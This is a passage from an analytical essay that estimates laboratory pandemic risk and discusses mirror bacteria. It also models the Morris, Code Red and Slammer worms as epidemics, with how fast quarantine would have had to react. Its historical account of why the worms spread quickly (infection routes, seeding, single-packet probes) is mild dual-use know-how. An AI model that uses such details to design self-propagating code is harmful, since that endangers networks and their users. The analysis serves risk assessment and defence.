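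Biosafety levels are designed for agents that do not respond to the precautions. An influenza virus may pass through a torn glove, but it cannot search for one. This matters when the system is adapted for other hazards, as when the AI company Anthropic modeled its AI safety levels on it. Biosafety levels also do not measure self-propagation. BSL-3 laboratories work with both anthrax and SARS, although an anthrax escape would probably affect only the people directly exposed, while SARS might spread from them to others.

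### Estimating the risk of a laboratory pandemic

Lipsitch and Inglesby tried to put a number on the danger. US laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens had reported four infections at BSL-3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, where one laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for a year. Models of an escaped pandemic influenza gave a chance of between 5 and 60 percent that a single infection would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a pandemic:

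Infections per laboratory-year: 4 / 2,044 ≈ 0.2%

Low estimate: 0.2% × 5% = 0.01% per laboratory-year

High estimate: 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1% per laboratory-year

The simple formula 1 − 1/R0 gives the upper figure of 60 percent when R0 is 2.5. Lower figures allow for weaker transmission or for control measures that stop some outbreaks early.

Past influenza pandemics have infected between 24 and 38 percent of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. For the share of infected people who would die, Lipsitch and Inglesby used a range from 1 percent, for a greatly weakened virus, to 60 percent:

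Low estimate: 24% × 7 billion × 1% ≈ 17 million deaths

High estimate: 38% × 7 billion × 60% ≈ 1.6 billion deaths

Their article gives 2 million and 1.4 billion instead. The 2 million looks like a mistake for 20 million, because their final estimate, an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, follows from 20 million, not 2 million.

Most of this range comes from the fatality rate, which varies by a factor of 60 and is unrelated to self-propagation. The chance of wide spread, which depends on self-propagation, varies by a factor of 12. The accident rate is also uncertain, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other biosafety levels. The true BSL-3 rate might be higher, though laboratories with extra precautions might have fewer accidents than average.

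Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that historical averages don't reflect the precautions in his own laboratory. He started from the same records but counted person-years, noted that none of the infections involved a virus, and then lowered his estimate of the risk step by step. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed almost every step.

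| Step | Fouchier's figure | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Viral infections among staff | Fewer than 1 per 70,000 person-years | Approved staff may spend little time in the laboratory; one institute's records give about 1 per 100 full-time years in BSL-3 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 times fewer infections | The factor is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | 65% fewer infections | The historical rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
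| Immediate antiviral drugs | 80% fewer infections | The drugs may not work against a new strain |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated and treated staff | 100 times less onward transmission | Probably 5 to 8 times less |
| Quarantine | 100 times less onward transmission | The factor is arbitrary, and somebody must notice the exposure |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | 2 times less onward transmission | The experiments were meant to reveal danger to humans |

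The first four rows together give a rate of one infection every 10 million person-years, or one every million years for a staff of ten. Fouchier then included the last three rows and estimated less than one escape with onward transmission every 33 billion years.

Fouchier was right that a well-equipped laboratory should be safer than average, but an estimate longer than the age of the universe suggests an error. His calculation multiplies the protections as if each worked independently, yet several of them fail together when nobody notices an exposure. If quarantine prevents 99 percent of onward transmission when staff notice an infection, but one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine reduces transmission about ninefold instead of a hundredfold. The absence of viral infections in the records is also weaker evidence than it seems. The true rate of an event that has not occurred in 2,044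 laboratory-years could still be as high as about 3/2,044, or 0.15 percent, not far below the 0.2 percent he wanted to replace.

Fouchier's last step also weakens the case for the experiments' benefits. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to humans. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false alarms.

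The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, commissioned an assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the firm estimated the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at between 0.002 and 0.1 percent a year, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 50,000 years. This is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, even though theirs was for a single laboratory. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), by Ritterson and Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, called for more basic research on laboratory accidents.

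Small annual risks also add up. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites a count of 14 laboratories working in 2017 on avian influenza modified to spread through the air between mammals. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates held for all of them, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years would be 1.4 to 13 percent.

### When isolating the sick is enough

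Whether an escape becomes an epidemic depends partly on when infected people become contagious. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003, as *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* recounts, Christophe Fraser and colleagues (2004) studied when isolating people with symptoms and quarantining their contacts can control an outbreak without vaccines or drugs. They identified three important quantities: R0, the time between one infection and the next, and the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, which they called theta (θ).

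The main result is easy to derive. Suppose that everyone isolates perfectly as soon as symptoms appear. Each infected person has by then infected θ × R0 others on average, and infects nobody afterwards. The outbreak dies out if that number is below 1:

θ × R0 < 1, or θ < 1/R0

With an R0 of 3, isolating people who have symptoms can stop an outbreak on its own only if less than a third of transmission happens before symptoms begin. If isolation prevents only 90 percent of transmission after that point, the limit falls to about 26 percent. Quarantining contacts can raise the limit, because some infected people are then already at home when they become contagious.

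SARS patients were most infectious seven to ten days after symptoms began, according to *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, so doctors had time to isolate them before they infected many others. *Avian Influenza* gives this as the main reason health authorities could contain the disease quickly. Laboratory-linked outbreaks of SARS occurred in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, but none became a pandemic.

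With influenza, the amount of virus in the body peaks about a day after symptoms begin, and tests can usually detect it two days before they begin. How much people transmit in those two days is less certain. If θ is 40 percent and R0 is 1.5, the limit is 67 percent, so isolation could work in principle, but it would have to prevent more than 55 percent of the transmission that follows symptoms. This is hard when many people mistake their illness for a cold and each infection leads to the next within a few days. COVID-19 was even harder to control this way. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* gives a central estimate of 48 percent for the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms, and at that level isolation alone works only if R0 is below about 2.1.

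The derivation is not specific to viruses. A "symptom" can be any sign by which defenders recognize an infected host, as long as they can act on it and doing so does not change θ. For SARS and influenza, the course of the disease largely determines θ, regardless of what health authorities plan to do.

### American policy up to 2026

A worker infected with a new influenza strain might pass it on before feeling ill, which is a good reason to focus on preventing the first infection. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. NIH lifted the pause in 2017, when the government began reviewing such projects individually. The government issued a broader policy in 2024.

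In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told the White House science office to write a new policy. Reason (2025) reported that September that the office had missed its deadline. The office did not approve the policy until July 20, 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes a ban on federal support for experiments that could seriously harm society and that seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving certain outcomes. Projects that NIH had already flagged were to stay on hold until agencies issued detailed guidance, due within 120 days, and set up an independent review body, due within 90 days.

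Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven such outcomes. They include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct agent, so the policy does not single out self-propagation. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some supporters of tighter rules feared the policy's wording was too vague. Experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worried that the ban would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

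Natural pathogens can escape too. In a second letter, Fouchier (2015) complained that many of the safety arguments against gain-of-function research apply equally to them. He meant this as a reason not to restrict gain-of-function research, but it is also a reason to extend safety rules to research on natural pathogens. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing its biosafety guidelines, which cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material, with a policy for all biohazards. The present guidelines would not apply to an unmodified influenza strain from an old freezer, but the draft policy would cover it in NIH-supported laboratories. The 1977 epidemic is a good argument for that change.

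### Mirror bacteria

In all these cases, researchers could at least study the pathogen or its close relatives, but mirror bacteria do not exist. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and known life mostly uses only one. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness throughout.

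In December 2024, Kate Adamala and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and might spread widely in the environment. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* counts 38 scientists behind the warning. Early enthusiasts had considered mirror biology a safety feature. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Ed Regis and George Church suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror organisms could not interact with other life and would be immune to natural infections, which would make them useful in industry.

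The argument about mirror bacteria depends on two properties, mirrored chemistry and self-replication, neither of which would be very alarming alone. Immune systems, enzymes and predators might fail to stop the bacteria because their chemistry is mirrored. Mirror-image drugs also resist enzymes, which is why chemists value them, but a drug does not multiply inside the patient. Because mirror bacteria would replicate, a tiny release could grow until nobody could remove it. Ordinary bacteria replicate too, but in most cases natural checks limit their numbers.

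Mirror bacteria would multiply outside a laboratory only if they divided faster than they died. Their mirrored chemistry should lower the death rate, because fewer things could attack them. But it should also slow division, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them, although some nutrients have no handedness. People who thought of mirror bacteria as harmless and isolated gave too little weight to the lower death rate. Confidently predicting a catastrophe would require measuring how much division slows.

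Norton's account of analogy helps explain why the warning deserves attention even without a single example. Enzymes and many immune receptors recognize molecules by their shape, including their handedness. The warning starts from this fact rather than from a general resemblance between mirror bacteria and known pathogens. The fact is much stronger support for the conclusion about weakened defenses than for any conclusion about growth in soil.

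The immune system would have some defense against mirror bacteria. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some ordinary bacteria, including anthrax, have capsules containing right-handed amino acids, and that a vaccine based on such a molecule produced antibodies. But immune responses that need help from T cells would probably fail, because cells could not cut mirror proteins into the fragments that T cells recognize. Existing antibiotics might not make up for this, since the simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggest that they would bind less well to their mirrored targets, although nobody can test this on a living mirror bacterium.

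Isolating the sick might also work less well than it did against SARS. Unlike influenza viruses, many kinds of bacteria can grow without a host. If mirror bacteria multiplied in soil or water, people could catch them without meeting anyone who was ill, and health authorities could not use Fraser's criterion to judge whether they could stop the outbreak.

By 2025, many scientists had accepted the case against building a mirror organism. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) reports that the synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone agrees" it would be a very bad idea. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes a campaign by some scientists to ban or heavily restrict such research. Others wanted more attention to the benefits. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a Japanese symposium where speakers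 expected new drugs, longer-lasting antibodies and materials such as mirror silk, and thought that making mirror life would speed up their development. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes an optical test that might detect mirror organisms if anyone made them.

Most of the promised products are molecules, however, and chemists can already make some mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. Self-replication is therefore a clear place for research to stop. Deciding how close to come is harder, because some tools that would make mirror drugs cheaper could also become parts of a mirror cell.

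## The Morris worm of 1988

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year computer science graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm and misjudged how fast it would multiply. On the evening of 2 November he released it on the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and military sites. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

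### What Morris released

According to the federal appeals judgment in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), Morris wanted to demonstrate how weak security on computer networks was. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice. He released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell.

The worm had four ways into a computer. Two relied on flaws in common network programs, one for delivering mail and one for looking up users. The third used machines that let in each other's users without a password. The fourth was to guess passwords, which was often easy because many people used names or ordinary words. Once inside, the worm fetched a full copy of itself, which then looked for more machines. It could run only on Sun 3 and VAX computers with versions of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's.

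*The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) is based on three reconstructions of the code, in which Spafford found nothing to damage files or steal data. The harm came from the number of copies. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) gives an hour-by-hour account. The worm was running at Cornell by about 5 p.m. and at Stanford by 9 p.m., and before midnight it had reached Berkeley, Princeton, Maryland and Utah. Administrators noticed it because their machines slowed down. Such slowdowns are usually measured by the load average, roughly the number of programs waiting for a turn on the processor. A machine that connects a site to the network normally has a load below 10 at night. At the University of Utah, the load rose to 100 within an hour of infection, and Princeton's main computer crashed after reaching 68.

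### One time in seven

Morris had foreseen that many copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm. Each new copy was therefore supposed to check whether another was already running. If it found one, the two were supposed to exchange random numbers to decide which would quit. But an administrator could have protected a machine by running a decoy that posed as a copy of the worm, so Morris made an exception to the rule.

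Spafford found that each new copy of the worm had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check for an existing copy. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two members of the MIT group that took the worm apart, found the same in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. The Second Circuit describes the exception slightly differently, as an instruction to copy anyway every seventh time a machine answered that it already had the worm. Either way, about one in seven of the copies that arrived on an infected machine stayed there alongside the one already running.

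One seventh sounds small, but it applied to every arrival. Suppose that ten machines on a local network have one copy each, and that each copy infects one of the other machines every three minutes, about the time the worm took for one round of its work. Six out of seven arrivals run the check, one of the two copies quits, and the total stays the same. The seventh adds a copy. Each round therefore multiplies the total by 8/7:

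Copies after n rounds = 10 × (8/7)ⁿ

| Time | Infected machines | Copies in total | Copies per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 38 | 4 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 144 | 14 |
| 1½ hours | 10 | 549 | 55 |

The number of copies doubles about every 16 minutes until the machines become too slow to keep up, while the number of infected machines stays at ten. In the SIR and SIS models a host is either infected or not, so with all ten infected at the start, they predict no further growth. These models would leave out the build-up of copies on infected machines, which is what made the worm harmful.

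Models that count only infected hosts work better for influenza than for the Morris worm, because the influenza virus multiplies inside the body and a second exposure adds little to an infection already under way. Hookworm is a closer biological parallel to the Morris worm. Adult hookworms do not multiply inside a person, so their number builds up through repeated exposure. A few may cause no symptoms, while hundreds can cause severe anemia. Epidemiologists who study such parasites therefore count the worms in each host as well as the infected hosts. The Morris worm needed the same kind of model, although other computer worms may not.

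Morris had also counted on machines being switched off, which killed every copy on them. The Second Circuit notes that this typically happened every week or two. We can test this safeguard with something like R0 for copies instead of hosts, counting the lasting copies that each copy leaves before it dies. A copy that runs for a week completes 3,360 three-minute rounds. If it infects a machine in every round and one arrival in seven stays, it leaves 480 lasting copies. Even if only one round in a hundred succeeded, it would leave almost five. To keep the number below 1 with a success in every round, the exception would have had to apply to fewer than one arrival in 3,360. Morris could have kept some protection against decoys with a much rarer exception, but he underestimated how often copies would meet.

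Other faults besides the exception also let copies build up. A copy that lost the coin toss kept running until it had gathered a list of targets and tried a series of passwords. If several copies reached a clean machine at nearly the same time, most of them failed to register with the others and could not be made to quit later. On a busy machine the check could time out, and the new copy then kept running as if no other copy were present. Overload therefore caused more copies to stay, which added to the overload. If half of all arrivals stayed instead of one seventh, the number of copies in the example would double about every five minutes.

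Spafford thought the one-in-seven exception was probably the main cause of the overload, while Eichin and Rochlis gave more weight to the faulty check. The speed at Utah somewhat supports Eichin and Rochlis, since the exception alone produces only about 14 copies per machine after an hour in the example. But a load of 100 need not mean 100 copies of the worm, because each attempted infection also started other programs. The infection rate at Utah may also have been higher than one every three minutes.

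### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

News reports put the number of infected computers at 6,000, a figure that is still repeated. Eichin and Rochlis trace it to the night of 3 November, when a Boston television crew interviewed two MIT officials. The officials said that the Internet had 60,000 hosts and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 percent "a pure guess". Applying it to the whole Internet gives 6,000. Some reporters explained this calculation, but others wrote that the worm had infected at least 6,000 machines.

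The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, found in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that nobody had made an official count of infected machines, partly because no organization was responsible for one. GAO also pointed out that the proportion of vulnerable machines at other sites differed from MIT's. Spafford reports that the University of Pennsylvania recorded 210 infection attempts in 12 hours but had no susceptible machines, while at the research institute SRI, between a third and a half of some 120 machines were infected.

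A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet told GAO that the true number of infected machines was probably between 1,000 and 3,000. This is better evidence than a guess about one university, though it depends on who replied. The lower end is hard to reconcile with a message from Stanford, quoted by Eichin and Rochlis, which said the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines. There were apparently about 2,500 of these, so if the message was right, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infections. The total was probably in the low thousands. A figure of 6,000 is possible, but no good evidence supports it.

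The figure does not help estimate R0 either. If 10 percent of hosts became infected, Britton's equation for the final size of an outbreak gives an R0 of only 1.05, but the equation assumes that every host is susceptible at first and that nobody stops the outbreak. Most computers on the Internet were types the worm could not infect, and administrators stopped it early, so the real R0 must have been higher.

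Estimates of the cost are just as rough. The same Harvard researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million. The true total must be above the lower figure, because GAO reports losses of $72,500 at NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, mostly in staff time.

### How the outbreak ended

University programmers did most of the work of stopping the worm. Before 6 a.m. on 3 November, Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted a repair for the mail program and advised administrators to rename the compiler, which the worm needed to install itself. At Purdue University, Spafford and his colleagues found that machines with the repaired mail program were still catching the worm, because it had other ways in. Until administrators closed all of them, a cleaned machine could be infected again, like a host in an SIS model. Staff at MIT's Statistics Center could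 not get rid of the worm because their machines kept reinfecting one another. Berkeley posted repairs for both flawed programs that evening, and by the evening of 4 November the worm was gone from most sites.

Many administrators had meanwhile disconnected their machines or shut off mail. Full disconnection protected clean machines, but shutting off mail still let the worm in by other routes and blocked the messages that explained how to stop it. Morris had telephoned a friend at Harvard, Andrew Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with three steps to prevent infection. The MIT group first saw it on Saturday, when the crisis was over. In 1988 the instructions for stopping the worm traveled over the same network as the worm, whereas isolating a SARS patient does not prevent doctors from learning how to treat the disease.

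The variety of machines on the Internet also limited the outbreak. In epidemic models' terms, every computer of another type was immune from the start. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that more variety would improve security, and compared it to genetic diversity. Spafford warned against promoting incompatible software as a defense, because it would hinder the open exchange that had helped people defeat the worm. He also observed that Morris could have included versions for other computers. The part of the worm that fetched files had room for 20 but used only three. Diversity therefore protects well against a worm already released, but less well against an author who plans for it.

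On 8 November the government's National Computer Security Center held a meeting of researchers and officials. The meeting's papers, *Post Mortem of 3 November Attack*, recommended common analysis tools for a "quick response team". Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, and other countries later created similar teams. GAO recommended going beyond emergency response and creating an interagency group to coordinate security across the Internet, because administrators had not known during the outbreak where to report the worm or whose instructions to trust.

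The people at the meeting also agreed not to distribute the worm's reconstructed source code. Eichin and Rochlis published a detailed description but kept the code private, arguing that adding a destructive line to working code takes far less skill than writing a worm from a description. By early December, Spafford knew of at least eleven reconstructions and thought secrecy could only gain time. The 2011 dispute over the H5N1 papers was about a similar question, but time was more useful in 1988 because repairs for the flaws already existed and administrators only had to install them. Even so, GAO heard that several manufacturers had not supplied the repairs more than a month after the outbreak.

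### What Morris intended

A jury convicted Morris in 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause damage. The statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes a loss of at least $1,000. The 1984 version had stated the mental requirement twice, once for the access and once for the damage, and Congress had kept only the first. The Second Circuit therefore held that only the access had to be intentional, and it upheld the conviction. According to a 1994 note by Spafford, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

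The court based its decision on the wording of the statute, but the result suits self-propagating programs. Their author controls the release but has little control over what follows, so a law that required intent to cause the full damage would excuse the people who most underestimated it.

There is good evidence that Morris miscalculated. Spafford had no doubt that the worm's author meant to infect as many machines as possible, but took the attempt to limit copies as a sign that the author misunderstood how the worm would spread, rather than that he didn't care. The warning that Morris and Sudduth sent also suggests a miscalculation. Morris could probably have discovered the problem by testing the worm on a few isolated machines. Within about a day of learning of the worm, the MIT group set up a small test network to watch it.

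"Without human intent" therefore only partly fits the Morris worm. After the release, no person had to trigger each copy, but Morris wanted the worm to spread from machine to machine, though not to pile up copies on each one. The 1977 influenza was a similar case if it came from a vaccine trial, as Rozo and Gronvall think. People would have deliberately exposed the first hosts without wanting an epidemic.

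The worm had no goals, since it followed fixed rules and could not weigh their effects. But Morris had written some of those rules to counter defenders. He expected administrators to use decoys and prepared a response before any had used one, which no influenza virus could do. The worm could not revise that response when it turned out to be a mistake. Morris understood within hours that the copies were multiplying too fast, but he had no way to change the rule in those already running.

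## Code Red and Slammer: fast worms measured as epidemics

Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003 provided much better data for testing epidemic models than the Morris worm, whose infections nobody counted. Both worms sent probes to random addresses all over the Internet, including large blocks that no computer used. Almost nothing else sends traffic to unused blocks, so researchers could identify infected machines by recording what arrived there, which gave them more complete case counts than most epidemiologists have had.

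### Two versions of one worm

Code Red infected computers running Microsoft's web server software through a flaw that a security company had announced in June 2001. Microsoft released a patch to fix it eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared in mid-July and spread slowly. The second began to spread on the morning of 19 July. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001), of the Internet measurement group CAIDA, counted 359,104 infected computers in about 13 hours, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to.

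Both versions spread through the same flaw, but only the second caused an epidemic, because the two picked addresses differently. A computer generates "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In the first version, every copy used the same seeds, so a newly infected machine went through the same addresses as the machines before it and added almost nothing to the search. In *Code-Red*, a message to a security mailing list hours after the outbreak, Staniford (2001) explained that such a worm can grow only linearly. The second version used random seeds, so each new copy searched different addresses and the worm spread exponentially.

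### The logistic equation

Let a be the share of vulnerable computers that are infected, and t the time in hours. Staniford's model is the logistic equation:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

K is the number of vulnerable computers that one infected computer finds per hour. The factor 1 − a is the chance that a computer it finds is not infected already. This is the SIR model with a recovery rate of zero, and K takes the place of λ. The solution is an S-shaped curve, in which T is the time when half the vulnerable computers are infected:

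a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, compared this curve with the number of probes that reached the Chemical Abstracts Service each hour. They set K to 1.8, T to 11.9 (just before noon, US Central time) and the maximum to 510,000 probes an hour. The table lists their curve's values beside the counts, minus the roughly 13,000 probes an hour that arrived before the outbreak.

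| Hour | Measured probes | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,600 | 16,200 |
| 11 | 103,100 | 84,300 |
| 12 | 282,300 | 277,900 |
| 13 | 453,500 | 448,100 |
| 14 | 508,000 | 498,600 |
| 15 | 500,500 | 508,100 |

The match is close, but Staniford and his co-authors chose three numbers to produce it, and many S-shaped curves would fit nearly as well. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, provides an independent check. They fitted the same equation to CAIDA's count of infected machines and got a K of 1.6.

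It is harder to predict K from the program itself. If each infected computer sends r probes per hour to random addresses, and N of the 2³² possible addresses belong to vulnerable computers, K should equal rN/2³². Moore, Shannon and Brown observed about 11 probes per second, so with 360,000 vulnerable computers:

K = 11 × 3,600 × 360,000 / 2³² ≈ 3.3 per hour

This is about twice the fitted value, perhaps because many machines probed more slowly or were switched off for part of the day. The equation therefore gives the shape of the outbreak better than its speed. Still, a probe rate and a count of hosts were enough for an estimate within a factor of two, whereas nobody can calculate the transmission rate of a new influenza strain from its genome.

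The curve also fails late in the day, when it stays level but the number of probes fell. The fall came in the last five hours before midnight UTC, mostly after the data that Staniford first used had ended. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, explained it by adding two processes to the model. People were patching, cleaning and disconnecting computers, and the worm's own traffic was overloading routers, which slowed its search. In their model, only about 60 percent of vulnerable computers were infected by 19:00 UTC, when Staniford and his co-authors thought the worm had reached nearly all of them. The newer model has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit the July data better whether or not its explanation is right. The worm's return in August provides a partial test of the two models.

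### Patching as immunization

Rebooting a computer removed Code Red from its memory but did not fix the flaw, so only a patch made the computer immune. Since K is proportional to the number of vulnerable computers, patching a share v of them multiplies K by 1 − v, just as vaccinating a share v of a population multiplies R0 by 1 − v.

Code Red started spreading again on 1 August, as programmed. Staniford and colleagues found that K had dropped to 0.7, or 39 percent of its July value, and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems. But Moore and colleagues, who tested 10,000 of the computers infected in July every day, found that only 32 percent were patched when the worm returned. They also counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of the first day. If the July outbreak had reached nearly every vulnerable computer, and only 39 percent of those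 were still vulnerable, the August outbreak could have infected at most about 140,000.

The August count makes more sense if Zou and his colleagues were right that the July outbreak missed a large share of vulnerable computers. In that case, 500,000 to 600,000 computers would have been vulnerable at the start, and 39 percent of that is 200,000 or more. The test is rough because networks that blocked the worm's traffic would also have lowered K, and a computer that changed its address could appear in the count twice.

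If infected computers stay infected, patching some of the others slows a worm but does not stop it. To end the outbreak, defenders have to clean or isolate each infected machine before it infects another. Infecting another machine takes 1/K hours on average, so defenders have 33 minutes when K is 1.8, and more than five hours when 90 percent of vulnerable computers are already patched and K is 0.18. Even incomplete patching in advance therefore helps, because it gives defenders more time. In July 2001 the patch had been available for more than three weeks. In the survey, the share of patched machines then rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day until the worm came back, after which the share doubled to 64 percent.

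### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch had existed for six months. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 74,856 infected addresses, but the true number was higher because errors in the worm's random-number generator hid some machines from the researchers' monitors. Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes.

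Slammer spread so fast because its whole program fitted into a single 404-byte packet, and one packet was enough to infect a machine. It could send that packet to one address after another without waiting for replies, whereas Code Red had to open a connection and wait for a reply that most random addresses never sent. Infected computers averaged about 4,000 probes a second early on, and the fastest that Moore and his co-authors observed sent 26,000.

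Researchers estimated that each computer infected by Slammer at first infected seven others per minute, and they gave the doubling time as 8.5 seconds. But 8.5 seconds, about a seventh of a minute, is the average time one computer takes to infect another. The number of infected computers doubles sooner because new copies start spreading at once. At a steady rate of seven per minute, the doubling time is ln 2 / 7 minutes, or 5.9 seconds. The 37 minutes they give for Code Red should likewise be about 26.

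Either figure implies an even faster outbreak than the real one. Going from one infected computer to 75,000 takes a little more than 16 doublings:

16.2 × 8.5 seconds ≈ 2.3 minutes

16.2 × 5.9 seconds ≈ 1.6 minutes

Congestion was the main cause of the gap between these times and 10 minutes. After about three minutes, the worm's probes peaked at 55 million a second across the whole Internet, roughly what 14,000 computers would send at the early rate. From then on, newly infected computers mostly competed with the others for the same bandwidth. A shortage of uninfected computers explains little of the gap, since in the logistic equation it delays the 90 percent mark by less than half a minute.

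With the total fixed at 55 million probes a second, each of the 4.3 billion addresses receives one every 78 seconds on average, and the number of uninfected vulnerable computers halves every 54 seconds. Infecting 90 percent then takes nearly three more minutes, or almost six in all. Some networks failed under the load, which would have slowed the worm further. *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms* adds a bandwidth limit to the epidemic equations and reproduces Slammer's total probe rate well.

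Slammer, like the Morris worm, contained no instructions to destroy anything and caused harm by overloading machines and networks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions canceled flights, cash machines that stopped working and data-entry terminals that failed at an emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington.

Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the type of packet that Slammer used, which was easy because little important traffic looked like it. The blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because nearly every vulnerable computer already had the worm.

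### How fast a quarantine would have to be

*Internet Quarantine*, a conference paper that Moore, Shannon and colleagues published a few months after Slammer, examined what an automatic defense would need to achieve. They set patching aside as a way to stop an ongoing outbreak, because people take days to write and test a patch and owners take longer to install it. After Code Red, it took sixteen days for most infected hosts to be patched. The alternative was to block the worm's traffic between computers.

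They modeled their simulated worm on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable computers and 10 probes a second from each infected one. They ran every case at least 100 times and judged a defense by the 95th percentile of infections after 24 hours, since a defense designed for the average outbreak would often fail. A defense succeeded if it kept infections to 1 percent of vulnerable computers. At first they assumed that every uninfected computer took part in the defense and received each warning at the same moment.

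In address blacklisting, computers refuse all traffic from machines known to be infected, so every new infection requires another warning. In content filtering, computers refuse any packet that contains a known piece of the worm's code, so one warning covers every copy. In a comparison of the two methods, blacklisting worked if the reaction took less than 20 minutes, while content filtering worked if it took less than two hours.

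The 20 minutes follows from the epidemic threshold. The simulated worm has a K of 3.0 per hour, so an infected computer takes 20 minutes on average to infect another. Blacklisting it sooner keeps R0 below 1. The same reasoning gave the condition for stopping SARS by isolating patients. Content filtering is more like a vaccine that everybody receives at once, so defenders only have to act before too many computers are infected. But a worm that changes its code or its method for each target could get past the filter.

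The faster a worm spreads, the less time there is to contain it. For a worm sending 100 probes a second, keeping infections to 10 percent required blacklisting within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Slammer caused seven new infections per infected computer per minute, so blacklisting would have had to take effect in less than 9 seconds. Content filtering would have had to start within about a minute to be in place before 1 percent of the 75,000 machines were infected. No administrator could have noticed the worm, identified it and distributed a filter in that time.

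The second part of the study assumed that only some networks filter traffic. Moore and his co-authors used a map of the 11,582 separately run networks that made up the Internet on the day of the Code Red outbreak. With a reaction time of two hours, the original worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable computers when three quarters of the networks filtered traffic at their borders. When the 40 best-connected Internet providers filtered traffic instead, the worm infected less than 5 percent, because those providers also carry traffic between other networks.

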